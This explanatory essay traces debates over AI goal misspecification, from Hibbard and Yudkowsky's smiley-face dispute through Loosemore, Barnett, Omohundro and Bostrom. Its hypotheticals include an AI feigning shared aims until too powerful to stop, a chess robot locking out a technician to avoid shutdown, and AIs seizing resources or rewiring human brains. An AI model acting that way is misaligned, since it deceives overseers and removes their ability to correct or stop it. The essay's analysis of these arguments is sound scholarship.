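
When Hibbard objected to a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky wrote in an email of 6 June 2006 that people run into the problem with supervised learning "using local search techniques", which can get stuck short of the optimum. He added that a network the size of a galaxy would have got the same result on the same photographs.

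In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argued that Hibbard's proposal would fail even with perfect learning. He supposed that the AI had learned exactly which human expressions Hibbard would call a smile. Once powerful enough, he thought, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies, because its makers had specified smiles when they wanted happiness.

The argument fails check (b), because a finished agent that searches only weakly never finds the tiny faces. Yudkowsky was open about this. He asked what would happen if the AI "possessed the power", and he said it would seem to work well until then. Just before the tank passage, he also explained why a capable AI would search. A chess program that only plays moves its author chose in advance can't play better than its author. To get a better player, the author has to program a search for winning moves and give up knowing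 which moves it will find.

Better data weaken the argument more than imperfect training does. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* gives several reasons why a modern image network would be unlikely to repeat the tank mistake. Engineers often brighten and darken training images at random, which makes the weather useless as a clue. They train on a million or more pictures from many sources, and they can check which parts of a picture the network relies on. In 2017 two researchers who quoted Yudkowsky's version of the story ran this check with a standard network and a picture of a tank. Blocking out the treads affected the result, while blocking out the sky made little difference.

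These precautions help most with conditions that engineers can photograph or imitate, and much less with objects that don't exist until a powerful AI makes them.

### Hibbard's three objections

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about the draft for ten days in June 2006, in a public email thread titled *Two draft papers: AI and existential risk; heuristics and biases*. Hibbard opened by asking Yudkowsky not to confuse his idea with other people's, assume a poor implementation of it, or criticize a version he had since replaced. Yudkowsky kept the 2001 passage because it came from a peer-reviewed journal and readers could follow it, but he added a footnote linking to Hibbard's response. Hibbard made three objections in that response, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006).

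One of Hibbard's objections was that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with a specific algorithm, the feed-forward neural network, in which signals pass from input to output without looping back. Hibbard was right about that. Reinforcement learning is a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, and many algorithms can implement it. The tank network wasn't a reinforcement learner in the usual sense, because its makers gave it the correct answers during training.

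But the tank story is relevant to the early stage of Hibbard's plan, in which simple machines learn to recognize happiness. Any algorithm that learns this from a limited set of examples has to generalize beyond them, and Yudkowsky pointed out that Hibbard had not presented one that avoids the problem. Hibbard could fairly have answered that nobody had shown that every algorithm has the problem in a dangerous form. The tank story is not enough to support Yudkowsky's wider complaint that there is a problem with using reinforcement learning for "pretty much anything".

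Hibbard also objected that even feed-forward networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one, and that Yudkowsky must have known this. In his email of 12 June, Yudkowsky agreed that any network can tell the two apart, since they are different images, but he cared about whether the AI would classify them differently. He imagined training data with three smiles labelled "plus" and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labelled "minus". The AI then matures and encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smileys. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits all fifteen labels, but so does a rule that also accepts smileys, and the AI can't tell from the new pictures which rule people wanted.

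A programmer who had thought of smileys could fix that case by labeling some "minus", but could not do the same for cases nobody thought of. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky mentioned a realistic tiny sculpture of a human face and an agent with a happiness counter set to an enormous number. He also mentioned Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage who was the subject of a long public fight over ending her life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI how to judge her case, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support.

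Hibbard gave a better reply in his last email, on 15 June. People depend on agreeing with one another about how to classify things, so he expected that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if agreement with humans reinforced its learning. He accepted that people disagree about some cases, but they don't disagree about whether a molecular smiley is a human.

Later experience supports much of this. Language models trained on huge amounts of human writing handle odd cases well, and they answer no when asked whether molecular smileys would make people happy. Yudkowsky also underestimated learned judgement in chess. In the same 2008 post he mocked the idea of making a chess player by training a network on winning and losing games, but Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now evaluates positions with a trained network.

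Stockfish still searches, though, and a search tests a learned judgement much harder than ordinary questions do. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, for example, using a learned score to pick from a list of candidate answers gave better answers as the list grew, but only up to a point. So Hibbard was probably right that a capable learner would agree with people about most things they could show it, but he gave no reason to think it would still agree about whatever an extremely powerful search turned up.

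### Was the smiley-face AI a contradiction?

Hibbard's remaining objection was that the scenario contradicts itself, because the AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet so unintelligent that it can't distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human being. Later critics have revived this objection most often, in various forms.

The objection fails against the 2001 proposal because of how Hibbard designed the system. A "relatively simple" machine recognizes happiness, and engineers hard-wire its classifications into a more intelligent machine. The more intelligent machine can know everything about the difference between smileys and people and still have a goal that counts both as happy. Yudkowsky's chapter had anticipated the objection that the AI would surely know this isn't what its makers meant. He answered, "The code is the AI," meaning that there is no separate AI to inspect the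 code and reject its mistakes.

Yudkowsky allowed that programmers might write code that takes into account whether they have written the wrong code. Programmers call this instruction DWIM, or "do what I mean". But someone would have to build it and could get it wrong. If they defined it as maximizing the programmer's satisfaction with the code, a superintelligence might rewrite the programmer's brain to make the programmer satisfied. Yudkowsky called "do what I mean" a major technical challenge that Hibbard's proposal never mentioned, though he didn't say such a failure was inevitable.

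The objection is stronger against the design that Hibbard proposed in 2004 and wanted Yudkowsky to discuss instead. In that design, one set of learning processes keeps learning to recognize humans and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognizes, while another set learns behaviour that makes those people happy. Because the recognizer is no longer frozen, it can improve as the AI becomes more intelligent.

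Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two designs. He thought the AI could make tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" and take that as agreement. Hibbard's description does allow this, because the recognizer decides who counts as human and is then trained on their agreement. If it once accepted something that wasn't a person, that thing's approval would help to confirm the mistake. Neither of them settled whether a capable learner would ever make the first mistake, and the question remains open.

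Hibbard had also asked Yudkowsky to test his argument on a stronger design. In his email of 7 June, Hibbard described an AI that recognizes human emotions as accurately as any person and keeps relearning how to do so. It counts death as the greatest possible unhappiness, so it has no motive to kill unhappy people, and it gives unhappiness more weight than happiness. It also models what makes each person happy in the long run. Yudkowsky dismissed all this as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. He was too quick, because the rule about death does block one disaster. But every item relies on the AI's judgement of who is a person and who is happy, and that judgement was what they disputed.

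Shane Legg raised a more careful version of the contradiction objection in the comments on *Magical Categories*. He thought intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine wouldn't fill the world with happy faces by accident. "It's not that stupid," he wrote, but he added that it could still do so if happy faces were its goal.

Yudkowsky answered that there is no single deep abstraction for the AI to find. An apple, for example, is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource. He also thought Legg's point counted against Hibbard, because if engineers reinforce a machine with smiling faces, and it understands that smiling faces are not happiness, it will go on pursuing the faces.

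## Did the texts assume that a powerful AI would misunderstand its instructions?

Hibbard's criticism that the early scenarios need a machine both brilliant and stupid became the most common popular objection to them. The psychologist Steven Pinker made it in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, mocking the idea of an AI that could work out how to rewire brains and yet cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also treated the problem as one of comprehension in her 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* It opens with "Do What I Mean", an old computer command that guessed what she had intended to type. She saw AI alignment as a larger version of this problem, in which machines have to grasp the intent behind ambiguous or mistaken instructions.

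Pinker had earlier made a point that helps the other side when he wrote, in a 2014 comment, that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." Katja Grace quoted the comment in *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Pinker was arguing that intelligent machines would have no reason to seize power, but Bostrom started from almost the same idea. He argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a machine can know exactly what people want without wanting it too.

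### Loosemore's nanny

Richard Loosemore of Wells College gave the most detailed version of the objection in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He discussed a passage in which Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI from 2011 to 2015, wrote that a superintelligence programmed to maximize human happiness might find it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a utopia. Loosemore pointed out that we would question the sanity of any person who proposed this, and found it odd to call a machine that proposed it superintelligent.

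He thought people believed such stories because they pictured one kind of AI, which he called Canonical Logical AI. It stores knowledge as explicit symbols, combines them by logic, and tries to maximize expected utility. He thought they also assumed a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the system never doubts a conclusion it has reached, even if its engineers tell it its reasoning is wrong.

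Loosemore argued that a superintelligence would know that it makes mistakes. It would know that its abstract symbols match the world only loosely, that its probabilities contain errors, and that limited computing power forces it to cut searches short, which sometimes changes the answer. He imagined the programmers telling the nanny AI that its dopamine plan is just the sort of error its reasoning engine can make. The scenario works only if the nanny replies that it doesn't care.

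Loosemore thought no coherent system could give that reply while knowing it was fallible, so the AI would notice the contradiction and redesign itself. It would become a "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", in which a conclusion has to fit a great many weak constraints at once. He said that about seven billion people were working examples of this type, and that the logical type had none.

The weak step in the argument is treating the nanny's goal as a conclusion it might have got wrong. Suppose the dopamine drip scores 100 under the nanny's utility function if it works, a utopia scores 60, and a failed plan scores 0. The nanny gives both plans a 90% chance of working, so the drip is worth 90 and the utopia 54. When the programmers protest, the nanny takes its own fallibility seriously and cuts the drip's chance of success to 70%, but the drip is still worth more, at 70 to 54. The nanny has also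 learned that its makers wanted something else, but what they wanted doesn't count in its utility function. So when the nanny says "I don't care", it can be accurately reporting its goal without claiming to be infallible.

Loosemore also questioned Yudkowsky's "do what I mean" example, asking why the AI rewires its programmers' brains first if it is supposed to check with them before it acts. The AI in the example was instructed only to maximize the programmers' satisfaction, not to check with them. Loosemore's question would be a good one about an AI with a rule to check first, and that rule might stop the AI if it clearly covered rewiring.

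Loosemore made a better point about design. In his swarm, the same web of constraints would handle both the machine's knowledge and its goal, so better knowledge might also improve the goal. Muehlhauser and Helm had described the kind of AI he was attacking in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). They stated in a footnote that they meant a future system with a utility function that assigns values to states of the world, not the reinforcement learners of the day. Their argument therefore assumes a goal separate from the machine's knowledge.

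Today's language models look more like Loosemore's swarm than like his logical AI. That makes his alternative worth taking seriously, but it doesn't prove his 2014 claim that even the worst-designed logical AI would make itself safe. In a later version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he wrote only that such a system would probably make itself safer.

### A wish-granter with no mind

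Critics who say that the early writers imagined a stupid genie often have one blog post in mind, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). In it, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in because you are in a wheelchair. But you have an "Outcome Pump", a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time until an outcome you specify occurs. You can also give different outcomes different chances of a reset. If the device resets 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

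"The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) describes a device that makes chosen futures more likely but doesn't understand English. Its user wants to save their mother from a burning building, so they show the device her photograph and set it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device has a regret button, but it makes any future in which the user presses it extremely unlikely. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on them.

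Suppose that only two things could get her out. A rescuer has a natural chance of 1 in 100, and an explosion has a chance of 1 in 100,000 but would throw her much further. The device always resets if she stays inside. If it keeps every future with an explosion and one in ten of those with a rescuer, the rescuer is 100 times as likely as the explosion. If it keeps only one in a million of the futures with a rescuer, the explosion is 1,000 times as likely as the rescuer. The device represents your wish equally badly in both cases, and the only difference is how strongly it selects for distance.

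The story therefore passes check (a), because nobody trained the device, and fails check (b), because a weak push would probably bring a rescuer. Yudkowsky himself made an exception for weak devices. He listed genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent separately from those for which no wish is safe.

Yudkowsky then tried to repair the wish. If you forbid explosions, your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Further rules would have to cover her injuries, her state of mind, the family dog, and whether it matters if a murderer dies saving her. He concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes all of a person's morality, because nobody can predict which values a powerful device will make relevant. His claim was about how much a goal has to contain. The story doesn't address whether an AI would understand its instructions, because the device in it understands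 nothing.

### Perverse instantiation

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which an AI achieves its final goal in a way that defeats its programmers' intentions. John Danaher's 2014 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives an example in which the programmers repeatedly try to fix the problem. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a smile. If the programmers rule out direct interference with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it puts electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

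Bostrom then raised the objection that a superintelligence must know this isn't what its makers meant. He replied, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its final goal is to make people happy, so it cares what its programmers meant only where that helps it reach the goal. For example, it might work out what they wanted so that it could pretend to share their aims until it was too powerful to stop. Understanding its makers makes this AI more dangerous, because it can deceive them better.

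Rob Bensinger of MIRI had summed up the idea in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, which answered an earlier statement of Loosemore's argument. He distinguished the "seed", the early AI that people write, from the superintelligence it might turn itself into. He wrote that the programmers' imperfect understanding still drives the superintelligence's actions "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values", in a passage that Matthew Barnett quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023).

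Bensinger argued that telling a seed AI to adopt better values once it is clever enough to know what they are would still require someone to write that instruction in code, for a machine that doesn't yet understand it. The programmers would have to give the AI a test for recognizing the right values, and if the test is slightly off, the AI will follow it and adopt the wrong ones.

This reply depends on the makers fixing the machine's goal before it understands people. Bostrom's chapter 12 has a similar order. He imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness, but programming languages have no such term, so the programmer has to define it all the way down to mathematical operators and memory addresses. A language model that can already discuss happiness sensibly changes the programmer's situation, even though neither Bostrom nor Bensinger thought a superintelligence would be confused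 by the word.

### Barnett's charge

Barnett, an AI researcher, published his post in October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. Many people were saying that GPT-4's common sense had refuted Yudkowsky. Barnett agreed with MIRI that these people had misread the old arguments, and said he was not accusing MIRI of thinking that AI wouldn't understand human values.

Barnett argued that MIRI's writers had expected it to be hard both to produce an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would and to make an AI care about maximizing that function. An AI that merely understands people doesn't solve the first problem, since it might lie or stay silent when asked. But GPT-4 answers ethical questions reasonably and usually does what a user intends even when the wording is poor, so Barnett thought the first problem had turned out easier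 than MIRI had suggested.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment on Barnett's post that at no time since 1996 had he thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said his writing had always been about getting something into an AI's preferences, which is different from getting it into the AI's predictions, and that progress on prediction doesn't help with preferences. Barnett answered that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was denying. Barnett was right, since his post conceded the point in its opening lines.

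### What the old passages support

One passage in Barnett's own footnotes, from the research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, supports MIRI's denial. They warned that a system clever enough to work out its intended goals might still not pursue them. They pointed out that people who learn what sex is "for" in evolutionary terms don't then decide that contraceptives are abhorrent. This is also a good answer to Loosemore, who cited seven billion humans as examples of a safer design. Those humans all understand evolution, or could, and mostly ignore its "purpose".

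The same passage also supports Barnett. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that putting people's full intentions into a machine-readable format is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". They compared this with recognizing cats, which a system can learn from examples although nobody can write down the rule. They therefore expected that an AI would have to learn human values, and called this a problem to be solved.

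Barnett also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares retold the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room after Mickey tells it to fill a cauldron. Soares said "the first difficulty" was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and connecting it properly to the part of the system that maximizes. These two tasks are close to Barnett's two hard problems, although the talk came two years after the period this report covers.

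Bensinger replied that the cauldron example was never about a machine that can't understand "fill". He said the difficulty is finding any ranking of outcomes that an AI could maximize completely and still just fill a cauldron without doing serious damage. His reply fits the talk and emphasizes how hard the finished agent searches. But on that reading, a good ranking is still one of the things missing, so the reply doesn't fully answer Barnett's charge.

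Critics who say that the writers expected AI to be stupid have their best evidence in MIRI's popular writing. In *Value is complex and fragile* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that a mind which didn't evolve with us "won't share our common sense" and "wouldn't know what not to do", and he advised readers to picture an advanced AI as an Outcome Pump. It was natural to conclude that the AI would be stupid, though a careful reader could take this to mean only that common sense doesn't come built in.

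In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his 2007 post saying that its example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". He said the point was the length of the shortest full description of human values, which matters because somebody has to get that content into an AI's goal. This is a fair account of the argument, but a reviewer of Barnett's post called the denial implausible. People who read the story as a parable about AI were reading it as Muehlhauser had told them to.

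One commenter also charged that Yudkowsky had clearly expected AI to grasp human concepts only after it became superintelligent, or very slightly before. As some support, Barnett cited a 2010 exchange in which someone remarked that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied that he would have to remember the line. Another commenter objected that the remark was about how quickly AI would go from one ability to the other, not about how hard it is to make AI safe. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the charge about timing, and Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

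### How much does early understanding help?

A commenter summed up Barnett's position as a piece of code that asks GPT what is good, and Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. The code is very short because the model already contains most of what the 2007 post said a wish would need. Another commenter replied that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and that nobody thinks this would make a superintelligence safe. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a person on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while an AI could consult a built-in model about every step of its plan.

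In the burning building, this would probably have been enough, since any current language model would reject the explosion if somebody described it. The harder test, as with Hibbard's machine for recognizing happiness, is a powerful search for plans that the model will rate highly. Barnett argued that the 2007 post set the standard at an ordinary person's judgements, and it does define the target that way. But Yudkowsky also wrote there that a sufficiently intelligent genie would do things that neither he nor his readers could think of.

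Even if the right goal has a short description, a wrong goal may have a shorter one. Suppose that writing out human values from scratch takes 10 million bits, but pointing to them inside a model that already understands people takes only 100. Pointing to "whatever people will approve of" might take 90. If a learning process favours simpler goals by a factor of two per bit, it favours the wrong goal by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. These numbers are invented, but a commenter under Barnett's post made the general point that the relative complexity of the goals is what matters. Real training also includes examples that can distinguish the two goals, and how well those examples work is an empirical question.

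Bensinger's reason to expect trouble was that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not necessarily when it has bad preferences. A defect in its reasoning will cause mistakes in many subjects, while a bad preference needn't make it any worse at astrophysics. A critic replied that trainers can bite back too, by marking down bad behaviour as firmly as they mark down false statements. Bensinger then imagined an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and believes the best way to do so is to behave as its trainers want. It would get the same marks as an AI with the right goal. The critic is right that training can shape behaviour in great detail. Bensinger's example shows why good behaviour doesn't establish what an AI's goal is, though it doesn't show that training would produce such an AI.

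A year after the post, Barnett restated his view without relying on what MIRI had said about specifying values. He wrote that around 2015 many people expected AI to receive a specific goal and pursue it rigidly to its logical extreme, and that language models don't behave like this. The objection is fair, because most of the texts do describe an agent of that kind. It disputes their premise about the kind of AI people would build, rather than claiming that they imagined an AI that couldn't understand its instructions.

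By 2025 the debate was openly about motives. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that AI built with anything like current techniques would have alien motivations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered them that year in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He agreed that knowing what people value isn't the same as caring about it, but thought that an AI that learns human-like concepts early is more likely to develop human-like motives too.

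Carlsmith also questioned how exact those motives have to be. He accepted that alien motivations, and even human-like ones with minor flaws, would be a problem in a system that people rely on to pursue the right long-term ends by itself. But he thought developers should aim for AI that follows instructions in safe ways, and that goal tolerates more error. Such a system most needs the motives that make it reject plans to go rogue. An AI with these motives could misjudge what people want in many small ways and still never search for the kind of plan that the Outcome Pump found.

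## Why did Omohundro and Bostrom expect capable agents to maximize?

Barnett describes the old expectation as an AI that receives a specific goal and pursues it to its logical extreme. That description fits Omohundro and Bostrom fairly well, though they reached that expectation by different arguments. Omohundro argued that a capable system would find and remove its own inconsistencies until it behaved like a maximizer, however it started out. Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at pursuing goals, then asked what a very intelligent system would do.

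### A machine that repairs itself

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit, Omohundro started from the rational agent of economics textbooks, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility. He admitted that this model describes people badly, but he thought it would describe AI much better.

Economists usually justify this kind of agent by showing that anyone who accepts a few axioms about consistent preferences must maximize expected utility. Omohundro saw that this wouldn't persuade anybody about machines, because an AI that evolved in some complicated way needn't obey the axioms. He argued instead that everything a system does uses space, time, matter or free energy (energy in a form that can do work), and that a system with inconsistent preferences will sometimes waste these resources. He called such a weakness a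 vulnerability.

Omohundro's example was an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It keeps driving from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley and back to Palo Alto. If each circuit takes 10 litres of petrol and the tank holds 50, after five circuits the agent is back where it began with an empty tank. No utility function fits these preferences, because San Francisco would need a higher number than Palo Alto, Berkeley a higher one than San Francisco, and Palo Alto a higher one than Berkeley, which is impossible. If the agent instead preferred Berkeley to Palo Alto, a utility function could assign 1 to Palo Alto, 2 to San Francisco and 3 to Berkeley, and the agent would drive to Berkeley and stay there.

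Inconsistent beliefs waste resources too. Suppose an agent gives each horse in a two-horse race a 60% chance of winning. For each horse, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if that horse wins. Buying both tickets costs $1.20, but the agent collects only $1 whichever horse wins. Omohundro called these arrangements Dutch bets, and he appealed to a theorem that an agent without any such vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

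Evolution also removes vulnerabilities, but only in situations that animals meet. When Omohundro was young, a male bird spent hours attacking its reflection in his family's shiny car bumper, and it came back every day for a month. If the world had long been full of such bumpers, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring. A machine that can inspect its own design can look for weaknesses in situations that have never come up, and repair them. In 2008, Omohundro added the condition that the repair must not use too many resources, and described the rational economic agent as the limit of this process.

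Omohundro's argument applies even to a badly trained system, which has more to repair. But a system too weak to model itself can't find the flaws it would need to fix, and Omohundro himself limited his claim to sufficiently powerful systems.

Bostrom built on Omohundro's work but doubted that inconsistency would harm an agent very much. Someone with inconsistent beliefs loses money only to a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and an agent that never bets can save itself the effort of fixing its beliefs. A capable agent could therefore be consistent where its goals are at stake and inconsistent elsewhere, as most competent people are.

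### The drives

Omohundro thought that agents with very different goals would want many of the same things. Omohundro called these wants drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." He named four in 2007:

- **Efficiency:** A system gets more out of the resources it has. It shifts them between its parts until an extra unit would help equally everywhere.
- **Self-preservation:** A system that someone has switched off can't further its goal, so it tries to stay on. It also guards its utility function, because a future version with other goals would work against its present ones.
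- **Acquisition:** More matter, energy, space and time help with almost any goal.
- **Creativity:** A system looks for new ways to turn resources into whatever it values.

Omohundro's usual example was a chess robot. "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship," he told an audience in 2007. He said it would want one because most resources are in space.

Resisting shutdown can take very little optimizing. Suppose a chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins, and it expects to win 60 of its next 100. A technician is about to unplug it for good. If the robot does nothing, it wins no more games. If it locks the door, and the lock has a one in ten chance of keeping the technician out, it can expect to win six. The robot only has to compare these two plans to choose the one that resists the technician. But it does need a goal that reaches into the future,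 and it must count the technician among the things it can affect. Ordinary chess programs don't consider anything outside the game. Stockfish searches millions of positions, but they are all positions on the board.

Omohundro didn't think that forbidding particular behaviour would work. In *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), he imagined the robot robbing people at cash machines to pay for its chess. Its programmers give it a revulsion to coming within 10 feet of a cash machine, so it robs people from 10 feet away. He preferred to start with systems that can run only on particular hardware, for a limited time and on a fixed energy budget. Engineers would prove mathematically that these systems stay within their limits, then use them to help design less restricted ones. He accepted that the limits would make the first systems less powerful.

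### An ideal designer

The 2012 chapter also contains the mathematics. At each moment t, from 1 to n, the agent receives a sensation sₜ and takes an action aₜ. U gives a number to every possible sequence of sensations, and P is the agent's probability for a sequence, given its actions. The rational action is

aₜ = arg max [aₜ] Σ [sₜ₊₁ … sₙ] U(s₁ … sₙ) · P(s₁ … sₙ | a₁ … aₙ)

where the agent assumes that it will choose its later actions by the same rule. This is close to AIXI's rule, with a utility function in place of rewards.

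Omohundro pointed out that the formula already includes learning. Suppose an agent has two pulls left on a slot machine with two levers. The left lever pays $1 with probability 0.6. The right lever either always pays $1 or never pays, and the agent thinks these are equally likely. With one pull left, the left lever would be better, with an expected $0.60 against $0.50. With two, pulling left both times yields an expected $1.20. Pulling right first yields an expected $0.50 and reveals which kind of lever it is. The agent then pulls right again for a sure dollar if it paid, or switches to the left for an expected $0.60 if it didn't. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = $1.30, so an agent following the formula tries the right lever first.

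A straightforward calculation of the fully rational action takes on the order of n × Sⁿ × Aⁿ steps, where n is the number of moments considered and S and A are the numbers of possible sensations and actions. With ten of each and ten moments, that is 10²¹ steps, so a computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 17 minutes to choose one action. With twenty moments, it would need about 6 million billion years. Omohundro concluded that full rationality takes too much computation in most environments, and that real systems have to approximate it.

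He therefore wanted a way to describe systems that are as rational as their limits allow, and he called them "rationally-shaped systems." The system is a simple machine with an internal state x. One table, T, gives its next state for each combination of state and sensation, and another, f, gives its action in each state. A fully rational designer then picks the best pair of tables from a permitted class C:

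best machine = arg max [(f, T) in C] Σ [s₁ … sₙ] U(s₁ … sₙ) · P(s₁ … sₙ | f(x₁) … f(xₙ))

Suppose C contains only machines that repeat one action on the slot machine. The designer picks the machine that always pulls left, which earns 1.2. If C also contains machines that can react to the first payout, the designer picks the one that starts on the right and stays there if it pays, which earns 1.3.

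Omohundro argued that the best design for a machine depends on how large it is allowed to be. The smallest machines repeat a fixed action, while larger ones have reflexes, then learn, then plan, and eventually redesign themselves. Expected utility never falls as the size limit rises, because a larger machine can leave its extra capacity idle, but it usually rises by less and less. He used this to explain why insects persist alongside animals with large brains, since a small brain is a better use of resources in a simple enough niche.

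This text does assume an optimal outer process. Omohundro gave evolution, economies, parents and AI researchers as examples of shapers, and his formula treats the shaper as fully rational, though none of these are. With ten internal states, ten sensations and ten actions, there are 10¹⁰ possible tables for f and 10¹⁰⁰ for T. A designer who tried every pair would have to test 10¹¹⁰ machines, far more work than the calculation Omohundro had just called impractical. Critics can fairly object here that real training doesn't find the best possible system.

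Omohundro's case for the drives depends little on his ideal designer. He used that designer to define "as rational as possible" and to explain why machines of different sizes should work differently. He derived the drives from the fact that almost every goal needs physical resources and that extra resources never hurt, since a system can leave them unused. He wrote that the drives apply to limited systems almost as strongly as to ideal ones. Insects, for example, avoid predators expertly with fixed responses that came from evolution, which is nothing like a perfect designer.

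An insect that can't plan dodges predators because its ancestors met predators. Similarly, a machine that works by reflex will guard its power cable only if the process that shaped it favoured guarding it. The drives of a system that doesn't search therefore depend on what that process happened to select, whereas a system that searches can work them out from its goal.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. This is easier to defend than it sounds, because he used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and so will choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. We might call him irrational, but he could still be an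 excellent planner. Bostrom also argued that even if there are moral facts that move any fully rational agent, a system could plan brilliantly and lack the ability to grasp them.

Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent. He also noted that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a chosen goal. He thought that simple goals, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, would be easier to build in than human values.

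Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He discussed survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. The list is close to Omohundro's, but Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. For example, people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

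This requires less than Omohundro's claim about self-repair. The agent only has to notice that certain things would help, without being fully consistent or close to a perfect optimizer, and Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to notice more often. No step involves training, so the thesis passes check (a). It fails check (b), but Bostrom's wording allows for this because he limited the thesis to agents with a sufficient level of intelligence.

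Bostrom also noted that an agent may have little reason to become more intelligent, for example if it has good advisers. He gave the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less.

Bostrom's boldest claim was that a superintelligence with no rivals could spread through the reachable universe by launching a single self-copying probe. He argued that this would take so little effort that even a small benefit would justify it. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from elsewhere to build faster computers and stronger defences. He made exceptions for agents that lacked the technology to do this easily, and for those whose competitors reached the resources first.

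### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom argued in a footnote that even an AI with the small goal of making 32 paperclips could pursue unlimited resources. Once it had made them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there were 32 and that they met the specification. He used the same reasoning in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* about an AI that has to make a fixed number of paperclips.

Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if 32 good paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. After one count, it is 99% sure that they exist. A second check brings it to 99.9%, a gain of 0.009 in expected utility, and a third brings it to 99.99%, a gain of 0.0009. The gains shrink tenfold each time but never reach zero. An agent that compares expected utilities exactly, and has no better option, will never stop building better instruments to check the count.

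Bostrom's argument depends on his condition that checking uses up nothing that matters to the agent. If each check lowers utility by 0.001, the agent makes the second check but skips the third, which would gain it less than that. An agent that ignores any difference smaller than 0.001 stops at the same point. Either agent could be a brilliant planner. To resist being unplugged, the chess robot only has to see that six wins are more than none, whereas the paperclip AI has to pursue tiny gains to keep checking. Of Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, this one comes closest to needing a perfect optimizer.

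The argument works better as a warning to designers than as a prediction. A programmer who writes down a goal and forgets to include a penalty for effort has made the mistake Bostrom described.

### When a fight isn't worth it

Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's probes face no serious opposition. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered an AI that might be able to defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. A lower chance of winning makes the drives less threatening because the AI is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try.

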